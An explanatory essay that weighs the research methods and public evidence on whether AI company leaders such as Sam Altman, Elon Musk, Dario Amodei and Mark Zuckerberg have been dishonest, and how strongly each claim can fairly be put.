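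On deceptive calls, chief executives used more extremely positive words, fewer anxious ones and more phrases like "everybody knows". Under the strictest definition of deception, which required action by the SEC, 29 extra extremely positive words in a call of typical length were associated with 3.5 times the odds of deception. But only 1.6% of calls were deceptive by that definition, so such a call would still have only about a 5% chance of being deceptive. An increase of 29 would also be unusual, because the average call contained just 21 such words.

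The labels are uncertain. Larcker and Zakolyukina assumed that executives knew when their company's accounts were wrong, so a chief executive misled by staff would count as a liar. Their method would also treat undetected lies as honest statements. Applying it to AI leaders' statements about safety would be even harder. Companies have to correct false accounts, which gives researchers a list of cases to learn from, but nobody keeps a similar list of false statements about AI models.

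### Conduct outside work

Another approach is to see whether people who break rules in private also break them at work. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014), in *Executives’ ‘Off-the-Job’ Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, used background checks to find executives with legal records, for offences ranging from traffic violations and drunk driving to domestic violence. Chief executives and chief financial officers with a record were more likely to be named later by the SEC for fraudulent reporting.

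Davidson and colleagues also looked at who owned expensive cars, boats and houses. Executives with luxurious tastes were no more likely to commit fraud themselves. But when the chief executive had such tastes, other insiders committed more fraud and the company's accounts contained more honest mistakes. Both problems grew the longer the chief executive stayed. Davidson and colleagues suggest that frugal leaders keep tighter control. This measure would be of little use for comparing the founders of frontier AI companies, because most of them are billionaires.

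Background checks are expensive, so the samples were small and contained far more fraud cases than a normal group of companies would. They also included only detected fraud. If investigators look more closely at executives who already have a record, that alone would produce some of the link.

In 2015, hackers published data on 36 million accounts at Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) matched the data to police officers, financial advisers, people the SEC had accused of white-collar crimes, and senior executives. Police officers and financial advisers who used the site were significantly more likely to commit misconduct at work. Companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer used it were more than twice as likely to engage in misconduct. A 2016 draft, *Do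 Personal Ethics Influence Corporate Ethics?*, still found the link after controlling for many differences between regions, companies and executives.

This is fairly strong evidence that private and professional conduct are connected, because the pattern appeared in four very different groups and the users had expected secrecy. But it is weak evidence about any one user. If the misconduct rate were 3% at other companies and double that, 6%, at companies run by a user, 94% of the companies run by users would have done nothing wrong. Having an account also doesn't prove that someone had an affair.

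### Why a useful test can be wrong about most of the people it flags

A test that caught 70% of serious deceivers and wrongly flagged 20% of everyone else would be better than any of the methods above has achieved. If 100 of 1,000 executives were serious deceivers, the test would flag 70 of them and 180 of the 900 others. Only 70 of the 250 people flagged, or 28%, would be deceivers.

In general, if *p* is the share of deceivers in the group, the chance that a flagged person is one of them is

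0.7*p* / (0.7*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*))

so the same result means very different things in different groups.

| Share of deceivers in the group | Chance that a flagged person is a deceiver | Chance that an unflagged person is a deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 28% | 4% |
| 30% | 60% | 14% |
| 50% | 78% | 27% |

The test would be very useful to a regulator who could audit only 250 of the 1,000 executives. Auditing the 250 it flags would find 70 deceivers, while choosing at random would find about 25. An audit does limited harm to an honest person, because it can clear them. But a newspaper that called all 250 dishonest would be wrong about 180 of them.

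Overall accuracy can be misleading too. The test classifies 79% of the 1,000 executives correctly, but someone who called them all honest would be right about 90% of them.

Real methods do worse than the hypothetical one. Larcker and Zakolyukina flagged the 10% of chief executives' calls with the highest scores, and only 3.9% of those calls were deceptive under the strictest definition. If 10% of statements were lies and a listener judged them as well as people did in Bond and DePaulo's review, only about 12% of the statements the listener doubted would be lies, little better than the 10% expected by chance.

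Combining tests can help a lot if their errors are unrelated. If a second test as good as the first also flagged someone, the chance that the flag was correct would rise from 28% to 58%, and a third such test flagging them would raise it to 83%. But errors about executives are probably related. An honest founder who is flamboyant and optimistic might have a large photograph, a large signature and a habit of saying "fantastic", and would fail several tests for the same reason.

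Nobody knows which row of the table applies to the leaders of frontier AI companies, because their rate of serious deception may differ from the rate at ordinary companies.

### Can language models do better?

Language models make it easy to rate executives from thousands of transcripts, but different models often disagree. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven models the same instructions and transcripts of the same 1,946 calls between large American companies and their investors. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was 0.52. The models agreed well on how positive the executives sounded (0.85) but poorly on integrity (0.32). Integrity here meant an aspect of company culture, not the honesty of a particular speaker.

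More precise instructions did not solve the problem. When the models were told to count specific details, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words, the correlation fell to 0.23. The models were no more consistent when they reported high confidence. Boustanifar and Mansouri mostly used inexpensive models from late 2025, and found that newer ones disagreed less, but still substantially.

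Agreement between models would show only that their scores are reliable. Studies of people who are not executives conflict on whether the scores are valid. Zhu and colleagues found weak correlations, but Wright, Ringwald and colleagues' *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* found that seven commercial models agreed with people's own ratings about as well as established methods do. Participants in the latter study recorded their thoughts freely or kept daily video diaries, which may reveal more than Zhu and colleagues' interviews about a stressful event. Zhu and colleagues also used a questionnaire with just two questions per trait, and its low reliability would have reduced the correlations. Training also matters, since *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that general-purpose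 models did worst and models customised for the task did better.

An older kind of software, trained on executives whose personalities people have already rated, has produced better results. Smulowitz (2026), in *Measuring CEO Meanness*, is applying this approach to chief executives' answers to analysts' questions, which are harder to rehearse than a speech. He cites a 2019 study by Harrison and colleagues in which the software's scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.67 with the ratings they were meant to predict. Those ratings came from trained observers who watched videos of the executives, so the software may have learned how executives come across, which may differ from what they are like.

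*Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) builds imitations of 25 chief executives from public material, then compares their answers with those of a human benchmark sample. The material ranged from 11 items for one executive to 242 for another. An imitation that answered as people generally do might still not answer as the executive it imitates would.

A language model's rating of a famous AI leader, even one based on a transcript, may also partly reflect the leader's reputation, because the model was probably trained on thousands of articles about people like Sam Altman or Elon Musk. Removing names from the transcript would help only if the model couldn't identify the speaker from the remaining text. These leaders' companies also make many of the models, including four of the seven that Boustanifar and Mansouri tested, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google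 and Meta. A researcher would have to check whether each model rated its own maker's chief executive more favourably.

None of this work has tested whether a language model can identify dishonest executives. To test this, researchers would have to collect ratings before anyone knew who had deceived the public, then wait for courts or regulators to establish the facts.

### Diagnosing public figures from a distance

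Psychiatrists have argued about judging public figures since 1964, when the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 of them whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. About 2,400 replied, and 1,189 said he was not. Some offered diagnoses, although they had never met him. Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won.

In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what people now call the Goldwater rule. Under the rule, psychiatrists may explain mental disorders to the public in general terms, but it is unethical for them to give a professional opinion about a public figure without having examined the person and obtained proper authorisation. In 2017 the association's ethics committee clarified that this covers professional opinions about a person's behaviour and speech as well as formal diagnoses.

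The rule protects people from confident mistakes that carry medical authority, and it protects patients who might avoid psychiatrists if the profession seemed to use diagnosis for political attacks. It also leaves almost no psychiatrist free to comment on a leader, because those who have examined the leader need the leader's permission and those who haven't may not give an opinion.

Critics think this silences useful expertise when the public most needs it. In *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump* (2017), edited by the psychiatrist Bandy Lee, several contributors argued that professionals have a duty to warn the public about a dangerous leader. The psychologists Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam objected in 2018 that an interview is not always the best evidence, because people can mislead an examiner, and that records of conduct and accounts from people who know someone well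 can be more valid.

The technical objection is a good one, and research on lie detection supports it. Years of documented behaviour may well reveal more about a chief executive than an hour of conversation. But that is a reason to study the record, which doesn't require a diagnosis. The rule allows psychiatrists to explain what research has found about narcissism or overconfidence in general, including how poorly such traits predict what one person will do. It doesn't bind journalists, employees or historians, who can describe what a leader did without naming a disorder.

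A diagnosis would not settle the most important questions about an AI company's leader, such as whether they are truthful about a model's dangers. Chief executives can describe those dangers accurately or lie about them whether or not they have a disorder such as narcissism. Their honesty has to be checked by comparing what they said with what the company knew at the time.

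## What do the public claims about AI leaders' honesty rest on?

Lying means saying something one knows to be false in order to mislead. Anyone who accuses an executive of lying therefore has to show what the executive said, that it was false, and that the executive knew this at the time, which is usually the hardest part to show. Calling someone a liar is a claim about their character and needs more evidence, preferably of several lies told to different people in different situations.

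The table ranks the kinds of evidence people rely on, starting with the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from the time, such as emails and transcripts | What someone said or wrote, and when | Whether it was true |
| Sworn testimony | What a witness will say at the risk of a perjury charge | Whether the witness remembers correctly or saw the event |
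| Findings by a court or regulator | That a claim survived an attack by the other side | Anything the court didn't need to decide |
| Independent reviews | What investigators concluded from private records | How they reached the conclusion, if the report is secret |
| Named recollection | What someone with a reputation to lose says happened | Whether memory or a grudge has changed the story |
| Anonymous recollection | That there is something worth checking | Whether the source was present or has an interest |
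| Inference from motive | That someone had a reason to lie | Whether they did |

This order is only a rough guide. A court's finding on the exact point in dispute is stronger evidence than any single witness's testimony, but courts often end a case without deciding whether anyone lied.

The public record on Sam Altman is unusually full, mainly because Elon Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's current and former leaders testify and hand over documents. Outsiders can therefore examine the claims about him closely. Having a fuller record doesn't mean that he is less honest than leaders whose private messages haven't been made public.

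### The board's statement and the law firm's review

When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. The announcement establishes the reason the directors gave, but outsiders couldn't tell from it whether Altman had lied to the board, left things out or just communicated badly.

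After Altman returned, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but had not conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

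The lawyers also concluded that the board's announcement accurately described its decision and its reasons. This means the directors sincerely believed Altman had not been candid, but it doesn't establish that they were right. The lawyers also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which would be true whether he had done nothing wrong or had misled the directors about something they could have forgiven.

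The full report might settle which it was, but OpenAI released only the summary, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes a statement from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman. They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The public doesn't know how the investigators assessed that accusation.

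The review's independence is also hard to judge. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported Altman's later testimony that he had agreed to return only if the old board left and the new one "would work with me". The directors who commissioned the review therefore got their seats through a deal that Altman had helped to shape, and a finding against him would have reopened the crisis they had just ended. Doubting the review on these grounds is only an inference from motive. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the new directors.

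### What Sutskever and Murati knew

Before the dismissal, Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. It began by accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows where some of the claims came from.

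Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. One section accused Altman of lying to her about the opinion of Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, on whether the model GPT-4 Turbo should go through the company's internal safety board. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about it, and at the deposition he didn't know whether the model had gone through the board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

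The memo also included a claim that Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever didn't check it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it removed Altman. But Gruber (2026), a technology writer, points out that Graham has not said Altman is honest and has a large financial interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator.

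Sutskever also testified from his own experience that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, then a fellow researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. This is better evidence than the Y Combinator story because two people can compare what they were told. But Altman may have meant to deceive them, changed his mind or wanted to avoid an argument.

None of this proves the memo wrong. When a lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the safety-board episode, he said no. He said he had instead learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. The memo named people the board could talk to, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about contacting them. He also didn't send the memo to Altman, because he feared that Altman would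 find a way to make the discussions disappear. The directors therefore acted without hearing the other side of most of these stories.

Murati's own evidence is more direct. In September 2022 she wrote a memo to Altman complaining that "constant panic" about projects and people was creating chaos. The memo is strong evidence because she wrote it more than a year before his dismissal, apparently for him alone. But the passages that The Standard quotes in its Reuters report are about bad management, not dishonesty. In a video deposition, a lawyer asked Murati whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had thought Altman was honest. After a long pause, she said, "Not always." She also said that he had undermined her work and set executives against each other.

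### The New Yorker's hundred interviews

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They had spoken with more than 100 people close to Altman, and with Altman himself more than a dozen times. They also obtained internal documents, including memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the reporters described these memos as an accumulation of "alleged deceptions and manipulations".

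In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said the case against Altman rested on many small episodes rather than a single conclusive piece of evidence. Some were trivial. Colleagues recalled that he claimed to be a champion table-tennis player, then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said he was probably joking. Other episodes were serious, such as allegations that he hid financial interests and deceived directors and executives about the safety tests a product needed.

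Farrow said a majority of the reporters' sources had found they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. That is a striking result from so many interviews, but the interviews weren't a survey. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to an investigative reporter, and one good source often suggests others who agree. The reporters also included Altman's defenders, and Farrow thought the harshest descriptions went too far. According to Farrow, Altman had described himself as a people-pleaser, acknowledged some problems with this and said he had changed over time.

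A habit of telling people what they want to hear could explain many of the complaints about Altman, even if he never planned to deceive anyone. The habit could still be dangerous in a chief executive, because a board that hears only reassuring things can't oversee the company, whatever the executive intends.

Reporters and courts treat claims from unnamed people differently. An article can repeat what an unnamed person said, but the other side in a trial can't question that person. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that when Musk's lawyer tried to bring up the New Yorker article at trial, the judge quickly stopped him.

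### What the trial of 2026 decided

Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission and enriching themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. While questioning Altman, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to others, The Standard reported. According to The Mendocino Voice, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had said such things under oath.

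Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. She described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, his candour and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that a former director also spoke of a "toxic culture of lying".

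Altman denied it, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he said he did not think so. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The Daily Journal reported that he also said he typically tells the truth but has occasionally lied. Almost anyone answering honestly would have to say the same, so we learn very little from the admission.

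Other witnesses supported Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that in all his direct experience Altman had "been honest with me". Taylor said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent the directors a note listing them. OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that Musk's side was attempting a "character assassination" instead of proving its claims.

OpenAI attacked Musk's credibility in turn. Its lawyers argued that he had sued because he couldn't control OpenAI and wanted to help xAI. Taylor testified that a group led by xAI made a formal offer for OpenAI in February 2025, six months after Musk sued. He thought an offer from for-profit investors contradicted the spirit of the lawsuit. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk told the jury his case was simple and that "it's not OK to steal a charity".

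Musk complained on the stand that the questions were designed to trick him, and the judge stepped in to ask him for a direct answer (PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) describes Musk losing his temper at times and Altman staying fairly calm. People are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, so neither man's behavior is a useful sign of who was telling the truth.

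On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its conclusion and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The jurors could reject the lawsuit without believing either Altman or Musk, because the time limit depended on when Musk knew enough to sue. Molo had told them otherwise in his closing argument, saying that OpenAI could not win if they didn't believe Altman. The legal scholars Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray, quoted in Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed*, wrote that a verdict like this one "does not tell us whether the complaint was right." The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes the accusations about Altman's honesty or Musk's.

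### Are eight witnesses eight pieces of evidence?

If each witness is twice as likely to report dishonesty when a charge is true as when it is false, one report doubles the odds that the charge is true. Eight independent reports multiply the odds by 2⁸, or 256. But if all eight witnesses are repeating what they heard from two people, their reports count as only two and multiply the odds by about 4.

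| Independent sources behind the eight reports | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the charge, if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 97% |
| 4 | 16 | 64% |
| 2 | 4 | 31% |

The witnesses against Altman relied partly on one another. Sutskever got much of his evidence from Murati, and according to Reuters, he testified that the two had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". The directors then received Sutskever's memo. If Murati misunderstood something in 2023, several people's accounts could repeat the mistake.

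But the witnesses drew on more than two sources. Toner and McCauley dealt with Altman as directors, so they could judge firsthand how open he was with the board. Murati and Sutskever each testified about their own work with him. Musk's complaint concerned promises from OpenAI's early years and didn't depend on the events of 2023, though as the plaintiff he had the most to gain if the jury distrusted Altman.

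How Molo found the witnesses also matters. OpenAI had about 770 employees when the board dismissed Altman. If only 1% of the people who work for an honest chief executive end up feeling deceived, a company of that size would still have about eight critics. The factor of 2 for each witness is therefore too high if a lawyer picked the critics from a large group and left everyone else out. But these critics included the chief technology officer, the chief scientist and two of the three independent directors, and few honest leaders lose the trust of so many of the people closest to them.

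The same reasoning applies to Achiam's testimony. Suppose the charge is that Altman misleads a third of the people he works with closely. Two-thirds of them could then truthfully say he had been honest with them, compared with all of them if he misled nobody. One favourable witness should therefore reduce the odds that the charge is true by a third. Achiam and Murati may both be right about their own experiences.

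### Did Altman mislead Congress about his equity?

One accusation against Altman is specific enough to check. It concerns his testimony about AI regulation to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator John Kennedy remarked that Altman must make a lot of money. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman replied, "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy seemed surprised and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent.

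What Altman said is not seriously disputed, because a transcript exists. Whether it was true depends on the meaning of "equity". No evidence has emerged that he owned OpenAI shares directly, but he confirmed in court in 2026 that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He was a limited partner in one of its funds, meaning an investor with no say in what the fund buys.

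Altman also once held a small interest in OpenAI through a fund run by Sequoia, a venture capital firm, and later sold it. News Minimalist's *Sam Altman reveals past equity stake in OpenAI contradicting earlier claims* reports OpenAI's reply that the investment was minimal and that he made it before joining full-time. Some critics also cite the OpenAI Startup Fund, which Altman legally owned, but that fund invests in other companies, so owning it isn't the same as owning equity in OpenAI. OpenAI told Axios (2024) that putting the fund in his name was the quickest way to set it up.

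The size of Altman's interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator is uncertain. Gruber heard from an unnamed source that Y Combinator owned about 0.6% of OpenAI, which would have been worth about $5.1 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Altman's share of that stake is not public. If it were 1%, a purely illustrative figure, his interest would have been worth about $51 million in 2026, or less than 2% of his fortune. It would have been worth much less in 2023, when OpenAI's valuation was far lower.

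At the trial, Molo asked Altman why he hadn't told the Senate about the fund. Altman agreed he hadn't mentioned it, but said people understand what it means to be a passive owner of many venture funds. Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor, according to AIChief's *Sam Altman a question of trust*.

Altman's words were accurate in an ordinary sense, since someone whose pension fund holds Apple shares wouldn't normally say they have equity in Apple. But Kennedy had asked about money, and a listener would naturally conclude that Altman would gain nothing if OpenAI became more valuable. That conclusion was wrong, even if the gain was small for him.

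It is unclear what Altman intended. He had run Y Combinator, so he very probably knew that it had a stake in OpenAI. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside him that day and has often criticised him, later argued that Altman should have disclosed it. But Altman was giving a quick answer to an unexpected remark, and may not have thought about the fund at all. The evidence therefore supports saying that his answer was incomplete and left a misleading impression, but not that he lied. A note from his preparation for the hearing could change this assessment if it showed that he had considered mentioning the fund and decided against it, but no such note is public.

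### The same ranking applied to Musk, Amodei and Zuckerberg

A court has ruled on the truth of one of Musk's best-known statements. In August 2018 he wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, with "funding secured". The SEC sued him for misleading investors. He and Tesla settled for $20 million each, and he stepped down as chairman. Musk neither admitted nor denied the accusation, so the settlement by itself isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

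Tesla investors also sued. Before the trial, federal judge Edward Chen ruled that the statement about funding was untrue and that Musk had made it recklessly, meaning that he ignored whether it was true. Musk testified that he had believed the money was available, from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund or from his own SpaceX shares. In February 2023 the jury found him not liable. The verdict is compatible with the ruling because the investors also had to prove that the false statement mattered to the market and caused their losses. The ruling is stronger evidence against Musk than any court has produced against Altman, but recklessness does not require knowing that a statement is false.

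The best-known document about Amodei is a message he sent to Anthropic's staff, which Wired published in July 2025. He said the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wasn't happy about it, but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. A year earlier, Anthropic had reportedly refused Saudi money.

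The message is good evidence that Anthropic changed its position and that Amodei knew the change had moral drawbacks. It isn't evidence that he lied, because he told his staff plainly what he was doing and why. To show that he was dishonest, a critic would need a public statement from the same period that contradicted the message.

Disputes about Anthropic's early promises rest on weaker evidence. After the company released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, some people in the AI safety community recalled assurances that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic had written in 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in those capabilities, which is weaker than a promise not to. Without a record of any private assurance, outsiders can't tell whether Amodei broke his word, changed his mind or said something more qualified than his listeners remember. Anthropic's withdrawal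 of its commitment to pause is on the public record, but it doesn't show that the company was insincere when it made the commitment.

The evidence on Mark Zuckerberg includes official records from a long-running privacy case. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Facebook, now Meta, of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations, and Zuckerberg wrote that the company had made "a bunch of mistakes". In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of violating the settlement. The company agreed to pay $5 billion, again without admitting the allegations, and Zuckerberg was required to personally certify its compliance from then on.

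These accusations are against Meta as a company. Zuckerberg controls Meta so completely that he is responsible for its conduct, but his control doesn't show which statements he knew to be false. Two of the five FTC commissioners opposed the 2019 settlement, partly because they thought it was too lenient on Zuckerberg. A fuller investigation might have produced evidence for or against him.

### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

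Many of Altman's critics, including Musk, Amodei, Sutskever and Murati, have founded rival AI companies. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's board and Anthropic's leaders briefly discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He didn't know which side had proposed it.

Altman's defenders have interests too. Achiam works for OpenAI and Taylor chairs its board. Ignoring everyone with something to gain would leave almost no witnesses, so it is more useful to look for statements that go against the speaker's interests. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His evidence against Altman could have reduced his own wealth, which makes it somewhat more credible, although he also ran a rival company. Documents can also help. Amodei and Sutskever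 compiled their memos about Altman while they still worked at OpenAI, before they had companies of their own to promote.

Contracts have kept other people silent. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that they risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused. Altman apologised and said he "did not know" about the threat to their equity but should have. Quartz then reported on leaked documents that suggested he did know, because he and other executives had signed papers containing such terms. His signature casts doubt on his denial because it shows he had the chance to read the terms, but it doesn't disprove the denial, since executives sign many documents they haven't read closely.

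OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from their agreements not to criticise the company. Some people leaving Anthropic had also signed such agreements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

Employees can also lose their jobs after a dispute about what they may tell outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company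 of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the rules. But the firings could affect the record even if OpenAI was entirely right, because other employees may now be more afraid to speak. An absence of complaints is much less reassuring when staff are afraid to complain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a leader is hiding a serious problem, and an 80% chance that someone would say so publicly if that were true. If nobody speaks, the chance of a hidden problem falls to 17%. If fear cuts that 80% to 20%, silence lowers the chance of a hidden problem only to 44%.

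### How strongly each claim may be put

A fair statement about an executive's honesty names the source of the accusation, includes the reply, and claims no more than the evidence supports. The table applies these criteria to the claims above.

| Subject | Wording the evidence supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal | "The board said Altman had not been consistently candid. He blames miscommunication and a breakdown in trust." | "The board proved that Altman had lied to it." |
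| The law firm's review | "WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust and said Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI has published only a summary." | "An independent review cleared Altman of dishonesty." |
| Altman's former colleagues | "Several senior former colleagues testified that Altman had misled people. He denies it, and a current colleague testified that Altman had been honest with him." | "Eight independent witnesses confirmed that Altman is a liar." |
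| Altman's Senate testimony | "Altman told senators he had no equity in OpenAI and did not mention an indirect interest through an investment fund. He says people understand what passive fund ownership means." | "Altman lied to Congress." |
| *Musk v. Altman* | "The jury found that Musk had sued too late." | "The jury believed Altman," or "Altman escaped on a technicality." |
| Musk's 2018 statement | "A judge ruled that Musk's statement about Tesla's funding was untrue and reckless. Musk said he believed it, and a jury found him not liable." | "A court found that Musk had deliberately lied to investors." |
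| Amodei and Gulf money | "Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment despite his moral reservations." | "The leaked message shows that Amodei's principles were a pretence." |
| Anthropic's early promises | "Anthropic withdrew a published commitment to pause, citing competition. Some people also recall private assurances, but no public record confirms them." | "Amodei never meant to keep his promises." |
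| Zuckerberg and privacy | "The FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy. The company settled without admitting it." | "Regulators found that Zuckerberg had lied to users." |
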